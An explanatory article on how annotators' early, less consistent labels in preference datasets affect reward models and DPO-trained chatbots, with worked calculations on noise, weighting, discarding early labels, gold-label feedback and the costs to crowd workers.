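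Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar prompts they rated. This broader figure is much less convincing, because the researchers matched the prompts but not the responses. When they also required identical responses, only 65 of 135 inconsistent pairs remained. In the other pairs, the person may just have liked one response better.

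Their most striking result concerns PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13 points. Both numbers seem too high. The 13 points are the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

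The flips come from a simulation that repeatedly drew panels of five people and took a majority vote. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent annotators reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent annotators did so on 11. The total, 28, would be 18.7% of 150 prompts. If that is where the headline figure comes from, using only consistent annotators changes the verdict on about 11% of prompts.

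I would also question what "inconsistent" means here, since nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice.

The researchers measured how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as child harm, relative to their ratings in general. Someone who gives every prompt about child harm a 95 therefore counts as consistent, while someone who carefully separates mild prompts from terrible ones gets a higher inconsistency score. This could explain much of the finding that consistent annotators rate prompts as more harmful, and it means the filter may remove some of the most discerning people.

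None of these analyses relates inconsistency to task position. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, psychological and behavioural traits explain very little of the inconsistency, but they didn't check whether people were less consistent in their first ratings, so their results don't show whether there is a learning phase.

The checks they propose for future datasets could answer this question at little cost. They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five people each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents per rating, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

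A team could test for learning by repeating some of each annotator's first 20 comparisons and some from much later, each after the same gap of, say, 100 items. If people change their early choices more often than their later ones, their early labels are less reliable or follow a different standard. If they change both equally often, practice hasn't made their preferences more stable.

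## What early labels do to a model trained on preferences

Nobody has shown whether people who compare AI answers go through a learning phase. If they do, the effect of their early labels on a trained model would depend on whether beginners choose erratically or consistently favor certain kinds of answers, and on what share of the comparisons comes from beginners.

### If beginners choose less consistently

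The Bradley–Terry model, on which developers base most reward models, treats early and late comparisons as equally reliable. To let practice matter, we can add the scale parameter from the economics experiments, here called the consistency factor *c*. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of answers A and B, the chance that an annotator prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(r_A - r_B)}}$$

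Similar factors appear in work on preference data. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses a factor that runs from 0, for an annotator who labels at random, to 1, for a fully committed one. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a version that can also be negative, for someone who systematically picks the worse answer. Both give each annotator a single value, but an annotator who is learning would need one that rises with practice.

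Suppose that A is better than B by one unit, and that *c* is 1 during the learning phase and 2 afterwards. Beginners then choose A 73% of the time and experienced annotators choose it 88% of the time. If 30% of the comparisons are early, A wins 0.3 × 0.731 + 0.7 × 0.881 = 83.6% of them overall. Standard training treats all the labels alike, so the reward model learns the difference that corresponds to 83.6%, which is ln(0.836 / 0.164) = 1.63. Late labels alone would have given 2. (Reward scores have no natural unit, so it doesn't matter that neither number equals the original 1.)

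The same calculation for other pairs shows that large differences shrink the most:

| True difference | A wins, early | A wins, late | A wins, pooled | Fitted difference, pooled | Fitted difference, late only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 69.8% | 0.84 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 83.6% | 1.63 | 2 |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 95.2% | 2.98 | 4 |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 4.12 | 6 |

The better answer still gets the higher score in every row. Random noise in early labels therefore shrinks the score differences but keeps the order of the answers, as long as every pair has the same share of early labels.

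If all annotators see the pairs in the same sequence, the reward model can also rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose answer A is better than B by 1, and C is better than B by 0.8. If annotators compare A with B only while they are learning, and C with B only afterwards, the fitted differences are 1 for A over B and 1.6 for C over B. The reward model then scores C above A, although A is better. Showing each annotator the pairs in a separate random order prevents this.

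Smaller differences matter even when the order is right. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different chatbots, because the next stage of training responds to the size of the rewards. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving away from its starting point. If the penalty has strength *β*, ideal training multiplies the odds of A over B by

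$$e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

With *β* = 0.5, a fitted difference of 2 multiplies the odds by 55, and a difference of 1.63 by only 26. A developer could make up for much of this by lowering *β*, since halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling the penalty. The correction won't be exact, because large differences shrink more than small ones.

### If beginners share a habit

Beginners may also be consistently biased. For example, they might favour longer answers because length is easy to see, and only later learn to check whether the extra text is any good.

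*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) models this kind of bias by adding a bonus to the reward of any answer with a certain feature. Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 0.2, beginners add a bonus of 1 to the long answer, and the consistency factor is 1 throughout. Beginners then choose the short answer 31% of the time, and experienced annotators choose it 55% of the time. If 30% of the labels are early ones, the short answer wins 47.8% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores the longer, worse answer higher.

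Collecting ten times as many labels, with the same share of early ones, would measure the 47.8% more precisely but wouldn't change it. Taking a majority vote among three beginners would make things worse, because the short answer would win only 23% of those votes.

Later training can amplify such a habit. Ferrara and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. They added signatures to AI answers and simulated annotators who, on average, favoured certain first names. When two answers differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans, the annotators chose the favoured kind of name about 67% of the time. A small model that initially showed almost no preference between the two kinds chose the favoured one 99% of the time after DPO. This can happen because, under the penalty formula,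 a bonus of 0.7 multiplies the odds by about 1,100 if *β* is 0.1.

The result with real annotators is less extreme. Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref, a public collection of comparisons that records who made each one. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators chose the longer one about 73% of the time. DPO lengthened a small model's answers by an average of 96 tokens (words or parts of words), or a third, and a larger model's by 68 tokens. Annotators favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly, but DPO hardly changed how often the models used it. Training can therefore amplify annotators' preferences, but it does not always do so. Longer answers are sometimes better, so not all of the added length is a mistake.

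Ferrara and colleagues assume that each annotator's bias stays constant, so their results don't show whether beginners favour long answers more than experienced annotators do. They do prove that if annotators have judged enough of the same pairs, one can estimate from the comparisons how their biases differ, but not how large the shared part is. This limit also applies to studies of learning, because the labels would be the same whether everyone was biased towards long answers or long answers were better.

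You could treat one person's early and late labels as coming from two annotators. You could then measure how much that person's preference for length had changed, but you would need other evidence to decide which preference to trust.

A habit is also hard to remove once the reward model has learned it. Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty while training a chatbot against a reward model. The chatbot's answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Features such as length and confidence are related, and when a chatbot can no longer gain reward from one, training may reinforce another instead.

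### Judgements that depend on the annotator's state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a more general model. They let the reward that an annotator assigns to an answer depend on the annotator's state *s* at the time:

$$P_s(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_s(A) - r_s(B))}}$$

The reward model learns from the average of these probabilities over all the states in the data. The effects of different states tend to average out like noise if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but the effect remains if one state is common and pushes choices consistently in one direction.

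In one of their examples, 20% of the labels come from annotators in an altered state that raises their chance of preferring A by 15 percentage points. This raises the overall rate of preferring A by three points, say from 50% to 53%, and the fitted difference from 0 to 0.12. With *β* = 0.1, that difference would multiply the odds of A by 3.3 in the ideal trained chatbot.

They suspect that annotators under sustained stress, for example from reading about abuse and violence, come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data showing that it happens, and their planned pilot study would only validate a way of measuring emotional style in chatbots. The preference should also grow with exposure and so affect later labels most, whereas a learning phase mainly affects early ones.

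The mathematics applies to any annotator state, including being new to the task. It also shows why beginners who share a vague guideline are a worse problem than beginners who each make their own mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 annotators give one label each, in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels are only as informative as about 48 independent ones. The correlation makes any estimate less precise but doesn't change the size of the average shift.

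A developer could easily miss the shift. Developers usually check a reward model by testing whether it predicts comparisons held back from training. If those comparisons come from the same annotators at the same stage, a reward model that has learned the shift will score well.

### How many labels are early

If all annotators give the same number of labels, the share of early labels is the length of the learning phase divided by the number of labels per annotator. A learning phase of 20 comparisons makes up 40% of an annotator's labels if they give 50, but only 1% if they give 2,000. The last column below shows how this share affects the fitted difference in the earlier example, which was 2 with late labels alone.

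| Labels per annotator | Share early, phase of 10 | Share early, phase of 20 | Share early, phase of 40 | Fitted difference, phase of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 40% | 80% | 1.52 |
| 136 | 7% | 15% | 29% | 1.81 |
| 500 | 2% | 4% | 8% | 1.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 1.99 |

The row for 136 labels corresponds to MultiPref, where 227 annotators made 30,847 judgements, excluding ties. For a real dataset, the share calculated from the average is an upper limit, because annotators usually contribute unequal numbers of labels. Suppose 100 people give ten labels each and another ten give 1,000 each. The average is 100 labels, so the estimated early share is 20%. But the two groups supply only 1,000 and 200 early labels, or 11% of the total.

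In that example, the 100 occasional annotators never get past the learning phase. Developers who want to represent the public therefore face a tradeoff. Recruiting many people for a few comparisons each brings in more points of view, but mostly from beginners, while relying on a few experienced people gives more consistent labels from a narrower group.

### When the learning phase might restart

These shares assume that each person learns the task once. After a long break, people might have to relearn part of it, as seemed to happen to the four students in Räbiger's experiment who resumed slowly after three or four days. If someone gives 2,000 labels in 20 weekly sessions of 100 and needs 20 comparisons to learn the task each time, 20% of their labels are early instead of 1%. If they need 20 the first time and only five after each break, the share is about 6%.

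New task types might have a similar effect. An annotator who has learned to weigh comments against speed in code still has to decide how to weigh caution against directness in medical advice. Some knowledge will carry over, such as how to use the interface, so the new learning phase may well be shorter.

New guidelines could do more damage because they affect everyone at once. If a team changes its rules on a Monday, all the pairs labeled that day get early labels, so giving each annotator a separate random order no longer spreads the early labels evenly. Experienced annotators may also have habits to unlearn. Their labels from before the change follow the old rules, so those labels could conflict with the new ones even if they contain few careless mistakes.

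Nobody appears to have measured such restarts in preference comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for sudden changes in the labels around guideline updates and new versions of the AI model, and using timestamps to find gaps between judgements. They want to detect stress, but the same records would show whether annotators choose less consistently for a while after each change.

### How much noise preference training tolerates

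Several recent experiments swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two models on one dataset of dialogues and one of summaries. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a small chatbot on about 20,000 comparisons.

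| Experiment | Opponent | 0% swapped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (Wang and colleagues) | Starting model | 76.0% | – | 71.6% | – | 61.5% |
| DPO (Wang and colleagues) | Starting model | 76.7% | – | 69.7% | – | 59.7% |
| DPO (Luo and colleagues) | DPO on unswapped labels | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | – |

The figures are win rates, and those for Wang and colleagues are averages over both models and both datasets. DPO's win rate fell a little more than the reward models' did. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also found DPO among the methods most sensitive to swapped labels. However, the two rows aren't strictly comparable, because Wang and colleagues tested a reward model by having it pick the best of 20 answers, but tested DPO on the trained chatbot's own answers.

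Early labels would rarely add this much noise. In the example with a true difference of 1, the drop from 88% to 73% is equivalent to swapping about 20% of the early labels. That is 3% of the whole dataset if 15% of all labels are early, as they could be in MultiPref, and 8% if 40% are early. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, swapping 10% of the labels lowered performance by about four points, so swapping 3% might lower it by about one. Random early noise is probably a minor problem for a project whose annotators each give hundreds of labels.

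The researchers' original labels already contained mistakes, some of which beginners may have made. The experiments therefore measure the harm from additional noise, and the first 3% might matter more or less than these results suggest.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows that accuracy is a poor measure of the damage wrong labels do to a reward model. Wu trained two reward models on 160,800 comparisons, swapping between none and half of the labels. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model, and when 33% were swapped for the larger one. Swapping 10% changed which answer the smaller model preferred in 11% of the test pairs, but lowered its accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, because changes from right to wrong were mostly offset by changes from wrong to right. Two models trained on equally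 good labels would probably also disagree about some close pairs, so the swapped labels may not explain the whole 11%.

Wu's results also complicate the idea that random noise leaves the order unchanged. In the smaller model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 when 10% were wrong and 0.29 when 30% were wrong, even though the labels were swapped without regard to length. This is probably because noise makes it harder to learn what good content looks like, so simple features count for more. Random early noise might therefore strengthen the same preference for long answers that a shared habit would.

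The effect also depends on which pairs annotators get wrong. A low consistency factor mostly affects close pairs. In the example, beginners' labels are equivalent to late labels with about 23% swapped when the true difference is 0.5, but only 4% or 5% when it is 3. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, the reward models learned almost nothing. Swapping the labels on the 30% with the largest differences did much less harm.

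Wu's result is worrying, but it overstates the danger from beginners' labels. Wu reversed the labels on all of the closest pairs, which teaches the model to prefer the worse answer. A beginner who can't tell which of two similar answers is better will still pick the right one half the time.

Noise on close pairs seems less harmful when it is random. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated annotators who followed the Bradley–Terry model, so most of their mistakes were on close pairs. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the noise-free ones, but performance still followed the predicted trend, though slightly less closely. The paper suggests that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out.

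A smaller set of labels can work better than a larger one, though. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, got better results from the 30% of labels that a small model assigned with the highest confidence than from a full set of human labels.

Systematic mistakes affect a reward model differently from random ones. Luo and colleagues simulated a simple reward model with several features and measured the angle between the true preference and the learned one. The angle was about 0.15 radians with correct labels, 0.38 when labels were swapped at random, and 0.59 when the swaps depended on an irrelevant feature. A standard correction for the overall rate of swaps reduced the total error in both cases by restoring the size of the reward differences, but it left the angles practically unchanged, so it didn't fix which features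 the model rewarded.

Some consistent mistakes are nearly harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on ratings that compared two answers on a seven-step scale, from significantly worse to significantly better. Moving every rating by one step hardly affected performance on a standard test, because the method learns the boundaries between the steps. Beginners who say "much better" when they will later say "better" may therefore do little harm to a model trained this way. But these shifts did not depend on any property of the answers. If a beginner instead moves ratings one step towards the longer answer, the mistake is the same size, but the model can learn it as a preference for length.

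## What to do with an annotator's first labels

A team that suspects its early labels are poor can delete them, pay for new ones, or keep them and hope that later labels outweigh the mistakes. It can also train annotators or choose them differently before labelling starts. Räbiger's thesis recommends discarding early labels or having annotators redo those items in the steady phase. It also suggests weighting each label by how many items the person had already labelled, matching the length of training to the learning phase, and raising pay for people who get past that phase. Räbiger doesn't test these suggestions against each other.

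Each practice depends on an assumption that may not hold for a given task:

| Practice | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Discard early labels | Their mistakes do more harm than the loss of data |
| Relabel early items | The new labels are enough of an improvement to justify the cost |
| Weight labels by position | Early labels mostly contain random slips, and the team can estimate how many |
| Train people before their labels count | Feedback teaches people faster than labelling alone |
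| Select people by early performance | People who start badly stay bad |
| Keep fewer people for longer | The task doesn't need many points of view, and people don't tire of it |
| Withhold difficult items | The team can recognise them in advance, and the model can do without them |

### One budget

Suppose 100 annotators each label 50 items, choosing between two options for each item. Their first 20 items give the team 2,000 early labels, of which 75% are correct, and the other 30 give it 3,000 late labels, of which 90% are correct.

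A label with accuracy *p* carries roughly (2*p* − 1)² units of information. That is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect label, so an early label is worth 0.25 and a late one 0.64. If the team gives label *i* the weight $w_i$, the total is

$$I = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i (2p_i - 1)\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The best weights are proportional to 2*p* − 1, which here means 0.5 for early labels and 0.8 for late ones.

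| What the team does | Calculation | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Discards early labels | 3,000 × 0.64 | 1,920 |
| Counts all labels equally | (2,000 × 0.5 + 3,000 × 0.8)² / 5,000 | 2,312 |
| Uses the best weights | 2,000 × 0.25 + 3,000 × 0.64 | 2,420 |

If early labels differ from late ones only in having more random errors, discarding them is the worst of the three options. Weighting all labels equally comes within 5% of the ideal, and discarding the early ones does better than that only if their accuracy is below about 67%.

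The formula is an approximation that treats all labels as equally variable, which is roughly right when accuracy is near 50% but not when it is 90%. Dividing by the actual variance gives, on a different scale, 5,333 units for discarding, 4,481 for equal weighting and 6,000 for the best weights, so discarding now beats equal weighting.

The original ranking holds for majority voting in the following case. Suppose the 5,000 labels cover 1,000 items, with five labels per item, and each annotator sees the items in a separate random order. Each label then has a 40% chance of being early. Voting gets 94.7% of items right if the team discards early labels and breaks ties at random, 96.8% if it counts all labels equally, and 97.0% if it counts late labels double. Most of the loss from discarding comes from items left with two labels or fewer, including about ten left with none.

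All of this assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, that they all improve after exactly 20 items, and that the team knows this. Räbiger's estimates of 20 to 40 items are too rough for a team to be that certain. A team that deletes each person's first 40 labels when people needed only ten items to improve would discard a lot of good data.

### When the first labels follow a different rule

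Discarding looks better if beginners are applying another rule. In the example from the discussion of changed standards, annotators slip on 10% of items throughout, but their early rule gives the wrong label for one item in five. Their early accuracy is 74%, almost the same as in the budget above, yet the voting results are quite different:

| What the team does | More slips at first | Different rule at first, all items | Different rule at first, affected items |
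|---|---|---|---|
| Discards early labels | 94.7% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Counts all labels equally | 96.8% | 92.3% | 64.7% |
| Counts late labels double | 97.0% | 95.4% | 82.8% |
| Replaces every early label with a late one | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.1% |

Weighting still gives the best average for the original budget, but it leaves many more mistakes on the affected items. If those items are all rhetorical questions, a model can learn the mistake as a pattern. A team that cares about them has good reason to discard the early labels, or to replace them if it can afford 2,000 more. Before choosing, it should check whether early labels predict other early labels well, which helps to tell whether annotators were following a different rule or making random slips.

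Replacing labels is expensive, but people do the work slightly faster the second time. When Markiewicz and colleagues had annotators relabel the same dialogues after the main work, the average time per text fell 11%, from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes. The annotators had already read those dialogues, so new texts might have taken longer.

Many projects relabel whole batches after finding too many errors in a sample. In *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark whose annotators judge videos, the researchers inspected 20% of each batch. If more than 10% of the inspected labels were wrong, they gave the entire batch to someone else.

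This rule would detect a learning phase only some of the time. For a batch of 50, the researchers would inspect ten labels and reject the batch if they found two or more errors. An annotator's first batch in the budget example has an error rate of 16%, so it would fail about 49% of the time. Later batches have an error rate of 10% and would fail about 26% of the time. Rejecting the first batch also means replacing its 30 better labels along with the 20 weaker ones, and the person who redoes the batch may be a beginner too.

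### Keeping people, training them and choosing them

The team could instead spend the same budget on 25 people who give 200 labels each. Only 500 of the 5,000 labels would then be early, and the best weights would yield 3,005 units instead of 2,420. Even if the longer assignment extended the learning phase to 40 items, as seemed to happen with Räbiger's students, the total would be 2,810. Under the approximation, keeping people longer helps far more than any way of weighting their first labels. But the team would have labels from only a quarter as many people, which is a serious loss if the labels are meant to represent the public.

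Paying annotators more once they reach the steady phase, as Räbiger suggests, would encourage them to stay, but it also means lower pay for people who work slowly because they are still learning. If the team uses labelling speed to decide who has reached the steady phase, it rewards people for skimming.

Training also uses up part of this budget. Having people practise on 20 items that the team then throws away is the same as discarding 20 early labels, so training helps only if feedback shortens the learning phase. It would beat the best weighting here only if people reached 90% accuracy after 12 practice items or fewer, and that ignores the work of preparing the feedback.

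Recent projects use more practice items than that. *MultiWorldBench* gave each annotator 30 and reviewed wrong or ambiguous judgements with them before the main work. For *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a study of how to evaluate explanations, annotators practised on 15 to 40 examples per task, and two of the researchers marked and returned the work so that annotators could learn from their mistakes. These numbers are close to Räbiger's estimates, but neither project reports deriving them from a measured learning phase.

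Training annotators for expert work takes much longer. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) describes a team that records the details of terrorist attacks for a research database. One stage of its training takes an estimated 25 to 40 hours, partly because new annotators do other tasks at the same time. That much training would not be worthwhile for someone who will label only 50 tweets.

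Annotators can also learn the wrong thing from examples. The *Rubrik's Cube* team left example explanations out of its guide because it didn't want to suggest what a good explanation looks like. If nine out of ten practice tweets are negative, annotators may learn to expect negative tweets. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reviews earlier work which found that workers judged relevance best when the training questions contained each label equally often.

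A gentler kind of training is an annotation curriculum, in which people label easy items first and harder ones later, and all the labels are still used. This seems sensible if beginners make most of their mistakes on hard items, but Räbiger's experiment on easy and difficult tweets couldn't establish whether they do. A curriculum also makes learning harder to measure, because the early labels are all for easy items. A compromise would be to hold back only the hardest items until people have labelled 20 others, and show everything else in random order.

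Some teams select annotators by their first results. Hata and colleagues could predict annotators' long-term accuracy from their first five tasks, but those five tasks together contained about 70 question-answer pairs. A shorter test may measure annotators while they are still learning. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, an annotator with 75% accuracy fails 47% of the time, but only 7% of the time after improving to 90%. In the budget example, a test on the first ten items would reject almost half of a group whose members all become equally good.

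### Feedback during the work

Teams can also use gold labels to teach annotators as they work. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) lists several uses for gold labels: weighting people's labels, excluding unreliable workers, training, and giving live feedback. A gold item can no longer test someone who has seen its answer, so a team that wants both training and measurement needs more gold labels.

Hettiachchi and colleagues tested "visible gold", which shows workers the correct answer immediately after they finish a gold item. Workers on Mechanical Turk drew boxes around all the faces in an image. They were scored on how much their boxes overlapped with the correct ones, with a missed face counted as zero.

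| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| No visible gold | 73.7 |
| Visible gold at the start only | 75.5 |
| Visible gold at regular intervals | 75.5 |
| Frequent at first, then less often | 75.7 |
| The same, with a score display, bonuses and blocking | 79.3 |

Workers who received feedback only at the start did work of the same average quality as those who received it throughout, but their work got worse over time, while the others' stayed steady. The workers had already qualified for this kind of task, so the feedback may have helped mainly by making them pay attention. That would also explain why its benefits faded when it stopped.

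In the last condition, workers could see their running score and its quality tier, and could earn bonuses. They got extra gold items after a failure and lost access after three failures in a row. Because these changes were made together, we can't tell which of them produced the gain. Blocking weak workers would raise the average even if nobody learned, and the researchers saw many workers leave early when they met visible gold items.

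Hettiachchi and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Gadiraju and colleagues on four simpler tasks, including sentiment analysis. Training improved performance by 5% and cut the time taken by 40%. If a team pays by the item, the faster work raises the workers' hourly earnings but doesn't lower the team's costs.

Frequent checks at first and fewer later suit a learning phase. This schedule used gold for 11 of a worker's first 100 tasks, compared with 20 when every fifth task was gold. When the aim is only to measure quality, a rule of thumb from earlier research is to make the number of gold items the square root of the number of labels a worker gives, or about seven for 50 labels and 45 for 2,000. With seven items, one mistake changes the measured accuracy by 14 points, almost as much as the whole learning effect in the budget example.

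### Models that follow changing accuracy

Using a fixed weight for the first 20 labels assumes that all annotators learn at the same pace. *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) instead estimates each annotator's accuracy at every step and uses the estimates to decide whom to ask next. The method keeps a set of guesses about an annotator's accuracy and reweights them as new labels arrive.

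Here is one such update in simplified form. We start with three equally likely guesses for an annotator's accuracy, 60%, 75% and 90%, which average 75%. The annotator then gets an item right. We multiply each guess's weight by the chance that an annotator of that accuracy would have done so, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1:

| Guess | Weight before | Weight × chance of being right | Weight after |
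|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The new average is 77%. A wrong answer would have lowered it to 69%. Before the next item, we move each guess a little at random, because the annotator may have improved or got worse. This makes older answers count for less and less. If there are no gold labels, we have to use other annotators' labels to judge which answer was probably right.

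Donmez and colleagues report that their method tracks accuracy well without gold labels and predicts the correct label better than a majority vote of all annotators. But Jung, Park and Lease (2014) point out in *Predicting Next Label Quality* that this evidence comes entirely from simulations. The method also models changes in accuracy as random, with no preferred direction, so it can detect that an annotator has learned but doesn't predict that a beginner will improve.

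Jung and colleagues let the change have a direction. In their model, a hidden number $x_t$ determines the chance that an annotator's label *t* is correct:

$$x_t = c + \varphi x_{t-1} + \text{noise}, \qquad P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x_t}}$$

The paper's example is a worker called Bob, who starts at $x_0 = -1$ with *c* = 0.1 and *φ* = 0.9. Ignoring the noise, the next value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so Bob's chance of being right rises from 27% to 31%. (The paper prints −0.5 because of an addition error.) It rises to 35% and then 39% over the next two steps, and eventually levels off at 73%. Bob's accuracy rises quickly at first and then more slowly, much as one would expect from a learning phase.

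In one test, a model learned from each worker's first ten judgements of whether web pages were relevant to a search, then predicted, one at a time, whether the worker's later judgements would be correct. The workers' own labels were right 59% of the time. Using the model's predictions raised this to 79%, while using predictions based on each worker's average accuracy so far raised it to 71%.

The improvement is smaller than it looks. To reach 79%, the researchers dropped every prediction with a probability close to 50%, so the figure covers only the cases where the model was fairly confident. The model also needs data on whether each earlier label was correct, but as Jung and Lease (2015) observe in *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, a team with gold labels for every item wouldn't need the crowd.

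Jung and Lease therefore asked how best to use a small number of gold labels. They compared checking a worker only at the start with spreading some of the checks over the rest of the work. In both cases, the first ten labels were checks. These are the shares of later judgements for which the model correctly predicted whether the worker was right, averaged over up to 49 workers:

| Gold labels per worker | All at the start | Some spread out | Some spread out, with estimates in between |
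|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 56.1% | 58.6% | 61.8% |
| 20 | 59.6% | 61.3% | 64.3% |
| 25 | 64.3% | 64.4% | 67.5% |
| 60 | 75.2% | 75.9% | 79.1% |

Spreading out the checks helped by two or three points when there were few gold labels, but hardly at all with about 25 or more. In the last column, the model also learned from labels without a gold check, using a cautious estimate of the worker's accuracy that was given less weight the further back the last check was. Learning from these unchecked labels helped more than spreading out the checks. When the model used these estimates, checking only at the start worked almost as well as spreading out the checks with 15 gold labels (61.3%) and slightly better with 60 (79.8%).

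These methods suit annotators who stay for a long time. Both studies excluded workers with fewer than 20 judgements, and an annotator who gives 50 labels will have finished a large part of them before there is enough data to model them well. For short assignments, one average learning curve for all annotators is probably more useful than a separate model for each.

### Setting difficult items aside

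In *Predicting worker disagreement for more effective crowd labeling*, Räbiger and colleagues propose keeping some items away from crowd annotators. The crowd first labels a small sample, which the researchers use to train a program to predict which items people will disagree about. They then apply the program to the remaining items. The crowd labels the items predicted to produce agreement, and the researchers decide whether to delete the others, send them to experts, or have people label only some of them.

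The program predicted disagreement only slightly better than guessing. It ranked a disputed tweet above an undisputed one 55% of the time after training on 500 tweets, and 61% of the time after training on 3,500. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers also used an early version to pick three groups of 1,000 tweets, with low, medium and high expected disagreement. Workers disagreed on about 30% of the tweets in each group.

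Even at 61%, a team that set aside 30% of its tweets would mostly remove undisputed ones. If the program's scores follow bell curves of equal width, about 40% of the removed tweets would be disputed, compared with 30% if the team chose at random. Modern language models might well predict disagreement better than this 2018 program.

The main objection is that some disagreement is real, and a better program wouldn't change that. In one disputed tweet, the writer declared that neither candidate deserved to be taken seriously until the moderator asked whether a hot dog is a sandwich. Annotators can reasonably label that negative, neutral or irrelevant. Räbiger and colleagues accept that some tweets are inherently controversial and suggest that a project may need an extra label for them. Doubling the votes from four to eight on tweets with high expected disagreement reduced the share of disputed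 ones only from 33% to 28%.

If a team deletes such tweets, its classifier will not be trained on them, but it will still receive them in use and will probably label them with confidence. If the team also removes them from the test set, the measured accuracy will be too high. The damage would be worse for preference comparisons, because the pairs that people disagree on contain the information about how their values differ. A reward model trained without those pairs would reflect only the preferences that nearly everyone shares.

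Sending difficult items to experts avoids some of this. Yang and colleagues had experts relabel 1,000 medical abstracts that a program had predicted to be difficult and 1,000 random ones. With crowd labels, a model trained on the random abstracts scored 2% higher than one trained on the difficult ones. With expert labels, the gap was under 1%. Expert labels improved both sets, but helped more on the difficult one. Using experts makes sense for tasks where they know something the crowd doesn't, but there are no such experts on questions like whether a joke is offensive.

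### What this costs annotators

Every way of keeping beginners' mistakes out of a dataset burdens someone, often the beginner. On Mechanical Turk, teams can restrict a task to people with a certain number of accepted tasks, and *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* found that 5,000 is a common requirement. In forum posts, workers reported taking a median of 2.25 months to reach that number, which is almost 200 hours of work at 20 hours a week.

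The figure is rough because it comes from a handful of online discussions. The work involved is mostly badly paid, since better-paying tasks tend to require the qualification. At the platform's median wage of $2.54 an hour, a worker would earn about $500 for 200 hours, compared with $1,450 at the US federal minimum wage.

So much prior experience may not help much with the task at hand. In the study's tests, requiring 2,500 accepted tasks gave work of about the same quality as the higher requirement, and the effect of lowering it further depended on the task.

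Screening questions have a similar problem, because people who fail them aren't paid for their work. If beginners fail because they are still learning, the team gets free work from people it could have trained. The study recommends a fairer method called controlled crowdsourcing, in which the team opens a short paid task to almost everyone and invites those who do well to the main one. The team could make the first task long enough to cover the learning phase, and judge people only on the last part.

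Rejecting early work does lasting harm to the worker, who usually loses the pay and whose approval rate falls. Two rejections in someone's first hundred tasks lower the rate to 98%, and it takes another hundred accepted tasks to get back to 99%. Quality was much lower among workers below 99%, so teams have a reason to require that rate, and a rejection can then keep a worker out of later tasks. A team that doesn't trust someone's first 20 labels can accept and pay for them but leave them out of the training set.

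### What a dataset should record

Most of these choices don't have to be final. A team that keeps every label and records when and how it arose can try discarding, weighting and equal treatment, and compare the results. A team that deletes early labels before publishing leaves nobody else that option. Räbiger suggests that crowdsourcing platforms store how many items a worker has already labelled for the current task. A useful record needs a little more:

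| Record | What researchers can do with it |
|---|---|
| A code for each annotator | Follow one person's labels without knowing their name |
| Position in the whole task and in the session | Find early labels, including those after a break |
| Time shown and time submitted | Estimate where the learning phase ends, and spot breaks |
| Guideline version | Separate the effect of new instructions from that of practice |
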